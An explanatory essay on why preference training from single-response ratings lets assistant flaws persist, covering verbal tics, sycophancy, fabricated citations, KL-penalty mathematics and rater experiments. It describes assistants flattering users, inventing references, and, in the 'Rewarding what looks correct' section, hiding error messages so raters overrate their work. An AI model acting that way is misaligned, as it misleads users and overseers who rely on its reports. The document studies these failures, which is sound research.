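# Assistant flaws that regular users notice and a rater of single responses misses

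## What a rater sees and what a regular user sees

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. A developer first trains the model on a very large body of text, then trains it again to answer people usefully. Much of this second training relies on judgements of single responses. A person, or a program standing in for one, reads one answer to a request, usually alongside another answer to the same request, and marks which is better.

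People who use assistants every day complain of faults that raters seem to have let through during training. The assistant opens answer after answer with the same phrase, approves of whatever the user proposes, or cites a paper that does not exist. Each of these can look acceptable in a single response, so it is unclear whether the raters missed the faults or noticed them and did not mind.

### How a choice between answers trains a model

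The method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It trains a model to give responses that people will probably prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI built from GPT-3.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rate responses to prompts, the text that users type in. The comparison data for training covered roughly 33,000 prompts, 80 per cent written by customers and the rest by the contractors. For each prompt, a contractor scored each of four to nine responses on a scale of 1 to 7, answered some yes-or-no questions about it (such as whether it followed the instruction), and then ranked the responses from best to worst, with ties allowed. A ranking yields pairwise comparisons, each a judgement of which of two responses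 to the same prompt is better. Ranking four responses yields six comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36.

OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. The difference between two scores represents the odds that a contractor would prefer one response to the other. OpenAI then used the score in place of the contractors' judgments. It gave the assistant a random customer prompt, had it write one response, scored the response, and adjusted the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely. A KL penalty discouraged the assistant from moving its probabilities away from those of the base model, meaning the model before preference training. Each round consisted of one prompt and one response, and the reward model had no input for how many earlier responses had opened with the same words.

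Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used a variant in which the worker held the conversation herself. For helpfulness data, the worker saw two responses at every turn, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued from there (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A conversation typically produced about four comparisons. Workers could also indicate how strongly they preferred the response they picked, but Anthropic dropped the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally.

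Developers no longer use either procedure, but they still use choices between two answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, describes products that collect choices directly from their users, sometimes by showing two answers side by side but more often with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Many teams that are new to the method skip human data and have another model do the judging, because good human data is slow and expensive to collect. Outsiders don't know the balance of human and model judgements behind the latest assistants. When a program can check the answer, as with a sum or an instruction to write only in lower case, developers can build the pairs automatically. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert calls the pairwise comparison "a convention, not a law" and lists alternatives that developers seldom use, such as written critiques and labels on individual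 words.

The comparison is also no longer the only thing that shapes a model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combines reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answer. Before a launch, staff talk to the new model in long sessions, and a small share of users try it while OpenAI tracks their votes and usage patterns. Some of these checks cover much more than a single response, but they mostly inform the decision to release. During reinforcement learning, the reward signals still apply to a response that the model has just written to one prompt.

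"Rater" here means whoever or whatever scores a response for training, whether a paid worker, a user pressing a button, or a model used in place of either. A model that replaces a worker gets the same material to judge, unless the developer also supplies a search tool or a batch of other responses.

### What each of them has to go on

A paid rater has the prompt, the competing responses, instructions and limited time. In Anthropic's project, workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, supplied 80 to 85 per cent of the comparisons in a typical week. Anthropic paid them by the task, which Bai and colleagues acknowledge encouraged quick conversations.

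These raters would have known the assistant's habitual phrases as well as any daily user. When Anthropic picked out its most prolific workers, roughly 20 people were producing about 80 per cent of its data, and judging by the size of the datasets, each of them probably compared thousands of pairs of responses. But they had nowhere to record what they knew, because the form only let them choose between two responses. If both used the same tired phrase, neither choice would count against it.

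Researchers disagree about how much a single choice reveals about a rater's preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, drawing on decades of survey research, that people asked for a preference often form one on the spot, under time pressure, from whatever stands out. They grant that a choice between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer usually reflects something stable. They doubt choices about contested questions of value and about content too routine to give anyone a reason for a preference, such as a generic greeting. In two sets of human ratings, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. That result is weak evidence about style, but the point about greetings is relevant to style because a rater may have no view on an opening phrase until asked for one.

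Someone who works with an assistant every day for months has hundreds of exchanges with it. She can compare today's answer with last week's, and she acts on the advice and finds out how it went. When a reference matters to her, she looks it up, or a colleague does and tells her. But her view also has gaps. She usually gets one answer at a time, so she cannot tell whether a better one was available, and she knows only her own conversations. She may also grow used to the assistant's manner, or fond of it.

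The thumbs-down button brings some of a regular user's experience into training, but each vote attaches to one response. If she presses the button the fiftieth time a phrase appears, and the training system stores her vote with that response alone, the data will contain an ordinary answer marked as bad and no record that she had already seen the phrase forty-nine times.

### An opening phrase, a compliment and a citation

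Suppose an assistant begins an answer with "Great question!" and then answers well. A rater who sees this once has no reason to object, and may reasonably prefer it to a rival answer that starts abruptly. A user who has seen the phrase fifty times this month finds it tiresome, and she is also right, even though the fiftieth response is no different from the first. This is a cross-conversation flaw, which means the problem is how often something happens across many responses. A rater can't detect it from a single response.

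The repeated phrase is a verbal tic. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of research and public complaints, defines a tic as a recurring expression or pattern only weakly tied to what the moment needs. It says that identifying one takes repeated observations, either across comparable conversations or within one long conversation. The review also warns against relying on the count alone, since a technical term recurs because the subject requires it, and reassurance may be the right response to several people in distress. To recognize a tic, a reader therefore needs to see several responses and have some sense of how often the phrase would appear in good writing by others for a similar purpose and audience.

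A compliment is harder to judge. A user describes her plan to leave her job and open a bakery, and the assistant calls the plan well thought out, which may be true. Suppose half the plans people bring to assistants are sound. If an assistant praises every sound plan and one unsound plan in five, its praise raises the chance that this plan is sound from 50 to 83 per cent. If it praises every plan, the chance stays at 50 per cent. The compliment can be word for word the same in both cases, so a rater who sees only that sentence cannot tell which assistant wrote it. She would need to see the assistant's answers to other people's plans, especially the bad ones. A regular user may come across that evidence by accident, or get it on purpose by submitting a plan she knows is foolish.

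Unearned praise is one form of sycophancy, which is agreement, praise or validation that the facts or the situation do not warrant. An assistant can be sycophantic in a single sentence, as Wu and colleagues point out. A rater can sometimes see this. If a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the assistant agrees, any rater who knows that the capital is Canberra can see the fault in that one response. A rater who had run bakeries might likewise see that this plan would fail and mark the compliment down, but she still would not know whether the assistant flatters everybody.

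So it matters a good deal who does the rating. In Anthropic's procedure, the worker who wrote the prompt also chose the answer, so a worker with a mistaken belief was poorly placed to penalise an assistant for sharing it. OpenAI's contractors mostly judged prompts written by strangers, so they had less personal stake in the answers but had to guess what the customer wanted. Lambert lists the choice between these arrangements among the field's open questions, citing sycophancy as the reason it matters.

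The citation differs from both cases. An assistant asked about sleep and memory cites a paper that does not exist, giving two surnames, a real journal, a recent year and a plausible title. This is fabrication, which means presenting an invented fact, quotation or source as real. Reading another hundred responses from the same assistant would not help detect it, because an invented reference looks like a genuine one. Detecting it takes outside information, and a search of the journal's index may take a minute.

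Anthropic's detailed guidance told workers to check specific claims, to treat any web link with great suspicion, and never to reward the assistant for a falsehood. Yet Bai and colleagues write that they did not expect much fact-checking, and that workers often preferred responses with web addresses that led nowhere, which a click would have exposed. The workers may have been rushing, or they may have felt that an answer with a link looked more thorough. Their choices alone do not show which.

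The reward model can learn the same weakness. Anthropic's researchers wrote two replies to a question about American presidential elections. One admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. The other gave a fluent explanation but said there were 270 electors, when there are 538 and a candidate needs 270 to win. Anthropic's model strongly preferred the fluent reply. The researchers caution that this example may exaggerate the problem, because they wrote the replies themselves and the model had learned only from machine-written responses.

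A rater has a better chance of catching invented information when the relevant facts are already on the page. Ouyang and colleagues found that on tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21 per cent of cases, against 41 per cent for GPT-3. This fits the idea that raters penalise the inventions they can see, but it is not a clean test, because InstructGPT also gave more truthful answers to general questions with no source text.

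### Why the flaws might persist

It is easy to confuse why a flaw arises in training with why it persists through training. The main explanations answer one question or the other, and sometimes both.

- Raters cannot see the flaw, because nothing in the material before them gives it away.
- Raters see the flaw and like it, as people may like agreement or a familiar turn of phrase.
- Raters have a slight liking, hardly noticeable in any one choice, and training amplifies it into a habit.
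- The flaw comes from elsewhere in training, for instance from the text on which the model first learned to write.
- The developer knows about the flaw and leaves it, whether because a repair would cost too much or because other measures look good.

More than one of these explanations can be true, and one that explains fabricated citations may not explain opening phrases. Even a habit that the model picked up from its first training text needs a second explanation for why preference training failed to remove it. Outsiders can find it hard to tell what part the developer played, but in at least one documented case a developer overrode a warning. OpenAI released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o although some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

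One way to tell the explanations apart is to give raters more information, such as twenty responses instead of two, or a search engine. If their choices change, they had lacked information. If they can see the user's mistake and still choose the flattering answer, more information will not help, and the developer has to decide whether to train on that preference at all. Raters did not introduce a flaw that is just as common in the base model.

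Whether raters can see these flaws matters for more than irritating prose. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Jan Leike says that alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, is still "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. The worry is that people will one day have to judge work whose faults they cannot detect. Everyday flaws in chat assistants might be a small early example of that problem, or they might show only that people enjoy compliments. Before blaming a persistent flaw on the raters' judgement, we have to establish that they could have seen it. A user may be reading "Great question!" for the fiftieth time, but that isn't evidence that a rater judged poorly if both of the answers they had to choose between began with it.

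## The theory: what comparisons of single responses leave out

The formulas behind preference training show why a score for single responses misses a phrase repeated across responses. They also imply that a phrase raters never notice stays about as common as it was before training, so the raters' failure to notice it cannot fully explain why an assistant overuses it.

### From choices to scores

Developers usually fit a reward model with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for turning the results of paired contests into scores. For a prompt x and two responses y and y′, the formula is

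P(y ≻ y′ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]))

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers y to y′. The score of y as an answer to x is r(x, y), and exp(t) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power t. If the scores are equal, each response has an even chance of being preferred. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73 per cent chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88 per cent chance.

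Conversely, if raters prefer y with probability P, its lead is ln(P / (1 − P)), the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. The developer adjusts the reward model until its predicted probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding five points to the score of every response to a prompt would not change them.

The prompt x can include the earlier turns of a conversation. A reward model can then learn to penalize a phrase that the assistant already used two turns ago, if raters penalized such repetition. But x does not include the assistant's answers to other people, or to the same person in earlier conversations.

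### What training does with the scores

Write π(y | x) for the probability that the assistant gives response y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) for the same probability in the base model. For each prompt, training searches for the probabilities π that maximise

(average of r(x, y) over the assistant's responses) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term is the KL penalty. KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the assistant's responses. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they separate. The KL coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, and a small β makes it weak.

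*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best possible π. Differentiate the objective with respect to each probability, with an extra term to keep the probabilities summing to one, and set the result to zero. Then ln π(y | x) must equal ln π₀(y | x) + r(x, y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every response. Taking exponentials gives

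π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π* is the optimum and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Each response starts from its base-model probability and gains or loses according to its own score. Dividing this expression for one response by the same expression for another removes Z(x):

π*(y | x) / π*(y′ | x) = [π₀(y | x) / π₀(y′ | x)] · exp([r(x, y) − r(x, y′)] / β)

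GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out two consequences of this ratio. Two responses with the same score keep the relative proportions they had in the base model, whatever the value of β. If their scores differ slightly, their probabilities can end up very different, because the difference in scores is in an exponent. With β as low as 0.001, the optimum is effectively a single answer.

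### Why frequency cannot enter the score

Suppose one assistant opens its answers in ten different ways, equally often, and a second always uses the same one of those ten openings. Both follow the opening with the same good explanation for a given prompt. If all ten openings score equally well on any given prompt, the two assistants earn the same average score, even though a regular user would notice the second assistant's repetition within a week.

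The reward model could mark down the favourite opening, but only by a fixed amount per use. If it deducts c points per use and a share f of responses contain the phrase, the average deduction is c × f. A user's irritation per use, however, rises with f, because she doesn't mind one "Great question!" a month but finds one in every answer maddening. No choice of r(x, y) can reproduce this, because r scores a single response and f describes the assistant's whole output. A fixed deduction can make the phrase rarer, but the developer would need another way to find out how rare it should be.

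The KL penalty does respond to frequency, since it compares the assistant's probabilities with the base model's, but the effect is weak. If the assistant drops nine of ten equally common openings, the divergence is ln 10, about 2.3. With β at 0.05, the penalty then subtracts 0.115 points from the average score. If raters preferred the remaining opening to the others about 53 per cent of the time, its higher score would offset this. The penalty also measures distance from the base model, not the quality of the writing. If the base model opened half its answers with the same phrase, the penalty would help to preserve that habit.

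Repetition might still affect the data through the raters' memories. A worker who has read the same opening two hundred times in a day may start to choose against it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) offers a way to express this by replacing r(x, y) with r(x, y | s), where s is the rater's state at the time. The paper is about stress, and its hypothesis has yet to be tested, but the formula fits boredom equally well. It notes that the datasets outsiders can study usually don't record what a rater saw earlier. Training then fits one score to choices made in many different states, and the raters' weariness with an opening becomes another fixed deduction, which would still apply after the opening had become rare.

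Longer lists of answers would not automatically supply the missing information either. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) describe how the standard choice formula mishandles near-duplicates. Suppose people divide evenly between "dog" and "cat" when asked for their favourite pet. If "feline" is added with the same score as the others, the formula predicts a third of the choices for each option, although a second word for cat should not make anyone less likely to choose "dog". The researchers also consider lists of one concise answer from GPT-3.5 and three fuller ones from GPT-4, all to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. Even if a large majority of raters prefer the GPT-4 kind, the fitted reward model can score the GPT-3.5 answer higher, because the three similar answers split the majority's choices. The researchers say the flaw is not pronounced in the usual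 procedure with pairs, but a developer who shows raters twenty answers also needs a model that can treat two answers as equivalent.

### What could start a tic

If all openings score equally, the optimal model uses each one as often as the base model does. A phrase that opens 1 per cent of the base model's responses still opens 1 per cent. Comparisons of single responses don't show how often a phrase recurs, which explains why preference training fails to correct a tic, but something else has to make the phrase common.

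The model may already have the habit before preference training begins, perhaps from the example answers that developers often train it on first. Otherwise, either some difference in score must favour the phrase or training must drift towards it.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that an assistant can drift towards its more common responses during training, even when raters like the alternatives equally. Training samples responses from the current assistant, so it updates on common responses more often than on rare ones. In their idealised setting, each outcome's update signal is its current probability times its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. The logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities grows at a rate equal to the difference between their signals.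 If two openings both score 0.2 above average, and the assistant uses one in 30 per cent of its answers and the other in 10 per cent, their signals are 0.06 and 0.02, so the first becomes even more common relative to the second.

Sinha and his co-authors write that the argument does not depend on unequal rewards. The two openings in the example can indeed score the same, but the equation also requires some other opening to score worse. If every opening scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the probabilities would not change. In one of their simulations, on a grid with four equally good regions, a standard training method put most of its probability on one region, despite a bonus for exploring. The grid is very different from a chat assistant. A KL penalty would undo this drift if training continued to the optimum, where openings with equal scores return to the base model's proportions.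 So the drift could start a tic mainly in training that stops early or has little or no penalty.

### A slight preference, worked through

The other possible starting point is a real but small preference. Suppose that a phrase appears in 1 per cent of the base model's responses, that raters choose a response with the phrase over an otherwise identical one without it 52.4 per cent of the time, and that the KL coefficient is 0.05. The 52.4 per cent figure comes from an experiment on raters' tastes, and the other numbers are illustrative.

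The preference gives a log-odds gap of ln(0.524 / 0.476), or 0.096. Dividing by 0.05 gives 1.92, and exp(1.92) is about 6.8, so at the optimum the odds of seeing the phrase are about 6.8 times what they were. Raising the raters' odds of 1.10 to 1 to the twentieth power gives the same result, because dividing the log-odds by 0.05 is the same as multiplying them by twenty. The phrase started at odds of 1 to 99, so it ends at about 6.8 to 99, which is 6.5 per cent of responses.

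A user who reads one answer in each of 100 separate conversations has a 2 per cent chance of meeting the phrase at least four times at the old rate, and an 89 per cent chance at the new rate. A rater who sees one pair of responses from the finished assistant has about a one in eight chance of meeting the phrase at all. The rater cannot tell from that pair that the phrase is overused, and in most of these cases only one response contains it, so the rater can keep slightly preferring the response that does.

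The developer would also have trouble detecting the preference. Because 52.4 per cent is so close to 50, it takes roughly 1,700 comparisons between responses that differ only in the phrase to distinguish the preference from chance by the usual statistical standard.

The outcome depends heavily on the KL coefficient. With everything else unchanged, it comes out as follows.

| KL coefficient | Odds multiply by | Share of responses with the phrase | Chance of four or more in 100 conversations |
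|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no preference training | 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.6% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.6% | 26% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 6.5% | 89% |
| 0.02 | 122 | 55% | nearly certain |
| 0.01 | about 15,000 | 99% | nearly certain |

The same taste among raters would hardly show in the assistant's prose under a strong penalty but would dominate it under a weak one. An outsider who counts how often the finished assistant uses a phrase therefore cannot infer how much raters liked it, unless the developer publishes the penalty's coefficient, β, and the scale of the scores. The scale matters because halving every score has the same effect on the optimum as doubling β.

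### When training adds flattery

The worked example assumes that responses with and without the phrase are alike in every other way. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, do without that assumption. Let g(x, y) be any feature of a response, such as 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 if it does not. They prove that, at the optimum,

(average of g in the trained assistant) − (average of g in the base model) = Cov₀(g(x, y), exp(r(x, y)/β)) / Z(x)

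Cov₀ is the covariance across the base model's responses to the prompt. It is positive when responses that have the feature tend also to have the larger weights exp(r/β). (The paper uses β for the inverse of the KL coefficient, so a coefficient of 0.05 is 20 in its notation.)

This theorem implies that a feature can spread without anybody liking it. Suppose half of the base model's answers are thorough, and it writes "Great question!" before 2 per cent of those and never before its brief ones. The phrase then appears in 1 per cent of all answers. If raters prefer thoroughness strongly enough to make every answer thorough, the phrase's frequency doubles to 2 per cent, even though no rater considered it.

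Shapira and his co-authors apply the theorem to prompts that contain a false belief. In one, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says she thinks so but isn't sure. They measure sycophancy as the share of responses that endorse the false belief. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) among the base model's agreeing responses and m₀ the average among its correcting ones. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, so sycophancy rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The worked example is a special case in which the phrase takes the place of agreement. How much the share changes also depends on the base model. If it corrects the user nearly every time, there are few agreeing responses for training to amplify.

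When the KL penalty is strong, training moves the assistant only slightly and the condition reduces to a comparison of means, so agreement increases if agreeing responses score higher on average than correcting ones. With a weaker penalty, rare high scores can reverse the outcome, so stronger pressure from the same reward can reduce flattery. In an example adapted from the paper's appendix, with illustrative numbers, every agreeing response scores 1, while 99 corrections in 100 score 0 and the hundredth is brilliant and scores 3. With a penalty coefficient of 1, training increases agreement. With a coefficient of 0.05, the brilliant correction outweighs all the other responses and agreement almost disappears.

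Only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting response can produce a gap between the mean scores of the two kinds. Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing response in each such pair and average them over all the pairs. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters correctly, this average equals the gap. A count of wins can point the other way. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60 per cent of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1 per cent of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54 per cent of pairs, but the average log-odds is −0.09, so the reward model scores corrections higher on average. If the formula does not describe the raters, the average log-odds can even have the wrong sign. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which the average favours agreement but the best-fitting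 scores favour correction.

It is still unclear why raters favor sycophantic answers. They may like a supportive tone even when they know better, or they may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test in their paper, that if shared mistakes matter much, training will produce more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Anthropic's early procedure had prompt writers judge the answers and OpenAI's mostly did not, but comparing their finished assistants would not settle the question because the companies' methods differed in too many other ways.

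To find out how often reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions and either added a user's wrong guess or had the user challenge the assistant's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 responses under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate, then scored them all with public reward models ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the responses meant to support the user had the higher average score. The rate was similar for all the reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer.

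Correction scored higher on the other 60 to 70 per cent of prompts. Style may partly explain why agreement scored higher on the rest. A model instructed to support the user probably writes more warmly and hedges less, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment.

Their next experiment is more persuasive because the prediction could have failed. They divided the prompts by whether the scores had favoured agreement or correction, drew N responses to each from a separate model, and kept the response with the highest score. This procedure, best-of-N selection, optimises for the reward without any retraining. As N grew, the share of sycophantic answers rose on the prompts where the scores had favoured agreement and fell on the others. A version of the same model that had gone through reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic across all the prompts than the version it started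 from, though this comparison involves only one pair of models.

The paper also derives a remedy. Subtract a penalty λ from the score of any response that endorses a false belief, with

λ = β · ln(m₁/m₀)

or zero if that is negative. Of all the assistants that are no more sycophantic than the base model, the one trained with this penalty is closest to what ordinary training would have produced. Applied to the phrase in the worked example, the formula gives a λ of 0.096, which exactly cancels the raters' preference. So a score for single responses can hold a tic down after all, if someone has already identified the phrase and measured how strongly the reward favours it.

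To use the penalty against sycophancy, the developer also has to know which users are mistaken and needs a program that recognises agreement, including tacit agreement. During training, the assistant may learn to agree in ways the program doesn't detect. The penalty also reduces agreement only to the base model's level, which may already be too high. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

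### Rewarding what looks correct

The rater of the bakery compliment and the rater of the invented citation both lack information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what training does when the rater sees only part of what happened.

Let s be everything that happened, including what the rater does not see, and let G(s) be its true value to her. She sees only an observation O(s). From it she assigns probabilities to the things that might have happened, and her score, G_obs(s), is the average value under those probabilities. If she chooses between responses according to G_obs, and the developer fits a reward model as though she had seen everything, the reward model learns G_obs, which is highest for the assistant whose work looks best to her.

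How much harm this does depends on what the rater believes about the things she can't see. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a real reference is worth 1 point to her, no reference is worth 0, and an invented one is worth −2 because it wastes her time. If she believes a plausible reference is real with probability q, she scores it at q − 2(1 − q), or 3q − 2. So if she thinks more than two-thirds of such references are real, she will prefer an answer with a plausible reference over an answer without one.

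Real and invented references get the same score, so the rule about equal scores applies to them as it did to the openings. At the optimum, the share of references that are invented is the same as in the base model, but references are more common. Suppose the base model gives a reference in 10 per cent of its answers, and 30 per cent of those references are invented. If preference training increases references to 40 per cent of answers, answers with an invented reference rise from 3 to 12 per cent, even though the raters never preferred fabrication.

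Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that installs software and can run a command that hides error messages. A rater who reads a log without errors has to guess whether the assistant skipped a step or hid a failure. If she is not suspicious enough, training favours hiding the errors. The researchers call this deceptive inflation, in which the assistant leads the rater to overestimate its work by more than the truly best assistant would, and scores better for it. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which the assistant makes its work less valuable to avoid being underrated. In their second example, the assistant fills the log with details the rater would rather not read, because she would otherwise suspect that it had done nothing. The researchers prove that if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, an assistant that looks best to the rater but isn't must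 show at least one of these faults.

The researchers tested the examples in small simulations with an artificial rater whose beliefs they set themselves. In the error-hiding example, the assistant changed its behaviour exactly where the theory predicted, and in the other example it did so with four exceptions. They then tried to fix the training by making it account for the rater's limited view. In three of four cases, the modified method found the best action where ordinary training had not, though the researchers attributed one of those three successes to luck. A real developer would not know the rater's beliefs so precisely, and even perfect knowledge of them is not always enough. If two outcomes look identical to the rater, her choices reveal only the average value she attaches to them, so no method can determine from those choices alone how much she minds an invented reference.

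According to Lang and colleagues, a rater who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the assistant behaves in general could give correct feedback without seeing any particular result. They consider this unrealistic, but a regular user who tests the assistant with a foolish plan begins to learn how it behaves in general.

However, even a rater who could see every detail of an episode would find nothing wrong with "Great question!", and in this theory the value G applies to only one episode.

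### How far real training follows the formulas

The optimum π* is calculated as if training could set the probability of every response to every prompt independently. A real assistant is one network with a limited number of parameters, so a change to one answer affects others. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that when the network cannot reach the optimum and the KL penalty is weak, training favours any reachable version that earns slightly more reward, however far it is from the base model. The easiest of these versions to reach tend to repeat a few safe answers. The prediction is qualitative and concerns rewards that record only whether an answer is valid, but it suggests that the formulas may understate how much variety an assistant loses.

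Developers also stop training before the optimum, so a slight preference would usually be amplified less than in the worked example. Other practices have the opposite effect. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes ProRL, a method in which the developer periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the assistant, because the accumulated KL penalty would otherwise stop the learning. ProRL is used for training on tasks with checkable answers. If a developer did the same with a reward learned from raters, each replacement would make the previous round's habits the new starting point. If each round reached its optimum and the raters' preference stayed the same, the phrase in the worked example would go from 1 per cent to 6.5 per cent in the first round, 32 per cent in the second and 76 per cent in the third.

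The scores are also inexact, because a reward model learns from a limited number of choices. Shapira and colleagues assume an unlimited number. If the model overrates a phrase by 0.1 points by chance, training amplifies the error just as it would amplify a real preference of 52.5 per cent. A tic in a finished assistant doesn't prove that raters liked the phrase, even slightly. To find out whether they did, someone has to show raters the phrase and count their choices.

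## Experiments on raters' taste for agreement and familiar wording

Most experiments on raters' taste measure only which of two answers a rater chose, though some give hints about why. The reason matters because raters who chose a flattering answer without noticing the flattery might choose differently after seeing twenty more responses from the same assistant, while raters who noticed the flattery and enjoyed it will probably keep choosing it.

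### The words a trained model favours

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether raters could be responsible for language models' overuse of words such as "delve" and "intricate". They started with the base and Instruct versions of a small Meta model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. The Instruct version had gone through further training, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

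The researchers took 9,853 abstracts of biomedical papers from 2020, before chat assistants were common, and had each model continue every abstract from its halfway point, which produced more than two million words per model. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times per million in Instruct's, an increase of over 8,000 per cent. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. The percentages are unstable, since 0.6 per million is only one or two uses in the base model's whole output. "Radar" also ranks high, apparently because several of the abstracts were about radar and only Instruct's continuations stayed on that subject. Still, Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and all but one of them significantly more often than the human authors did in the real second halves.

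Instruct differs from the base model in more than preference training, so the counts alone cannot show that raters caused the change in wording. To test the raters' role, Juzek and Ward had GPT-4o reduce each of 50 abstracts to keywords, then had Instruct write 500 new abstracts from each set. They discarded abstracts shorter than 90 words or longer than 110. They also discarded those containing any of 21 notorious words, such as "realm", because readers had already turned against these words. They scored the remaining 8,710 by vocabulary, giving more weight to words whose frequency had risen more between the base model and Instruct. For each original abstract, they paired the highest-scoring version with the lowest-scoring one, and they kept the 30 pairs with the widest gaps. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 points and the low-scoring ones 1.7, at almost the same length.

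Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people in countries of the Global South where English is widely used, because technology companies often hire raters there. Nine in ten were in Africa. Each person saw 20 of the pairs, along with five items that checked attention and English. Juzek and Ward excluded 187 people, 158 of them for failing the attention checks, which left 4,039 ratings. People chose the abstract with more of the words that Instruct uses especially often in 52.4 per cent of these ratings, and the other abstract in 47.6 per cent.

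A chi-square test gave a value of 9.4. A value that large would occur in fewer than one in a hundred experiments if people had no preference and all 4,039 ratings were independent. But the ratings may not have been independent, because about 213 people gave roughly 19 ratings each, and each pair of abstracts received about 135. The two abstracts in a pair were written separately, so one might be clearer for reasons unrelated to the scored words, which would push all of that pair's ratings toward the same abstract.

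Juzek and Ward also fitted a mixed model, which allows for differences between people and between pairs. It estimated the preference for the high-scoring abstract at 0.524, with a z of 33.2. A z is the number of standard errors between an estimate and a reference value, which here appears to be zero. That would test only whether people ever choose the high-scoring abstract. The value for indifference is 0.5. Dividing 0.524 by 33.2 gives a standard error of 0.0158, so the estimate is only 1.5 standard errors above indifference. If people had no preference, a result at least that far from 0.5 would occur about one time in eight.

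These figures give a 95 per cent interval of 49.3 to 55.5 per cent. In the previous section's worked example, with a KL coefficient of 0.05, the phrase would appear in 0.6 per cent of responses at the lower end of the interval and 45 per cent at the upper end. The paper describes the variation between pairs as low, but its reported variance of 0.006 corresponds to a standard deviation of almost 8 percentage points, about three times the effect. Adding pairs would narrow the interval much faster than adding ratings of the same 30 pairs. The 52.4 per cent is also for a whole set of words, and a single word would presumably have less influence.

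After seeing the results, Juzek and Ward noticed that people chose the high-scoring abstract only 46.6 per cent of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5 per cent when it did not. They had not planned this comparison. They suggest that the word may have stuck out and put people off, as "delve" seems to have done in earlier research. Judging by the averages, about eight of the 30 pairs contained "nuanced". With so few pairs, and so much variation between them, 46.6 per cent is only about one standard error below the 50 per cent expected if people had no preference.

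The word "nuanced" also distorts the scoring. A single use adds 8.3 points, more than the average total for a high-scoring abstract, so pairs containing it had especially wide score gaps. Raters showed the weakest preference for the high-scoring version in these pairs, though they should have shown the strongest if the score tracked what they enjoy.

If people did react against "nuanced", then noticing a word and liking it are harder to separate than they seem. Readers might slightly favour a word without noticing it, then stop favouring it once they recognise it as a mannerism. More exposure could then change raters' taste as well as their awareness. Every participant read up to 40 abstracts by the same model, so comparing choices from the start and end of the session would be an easy way to look for such a change.

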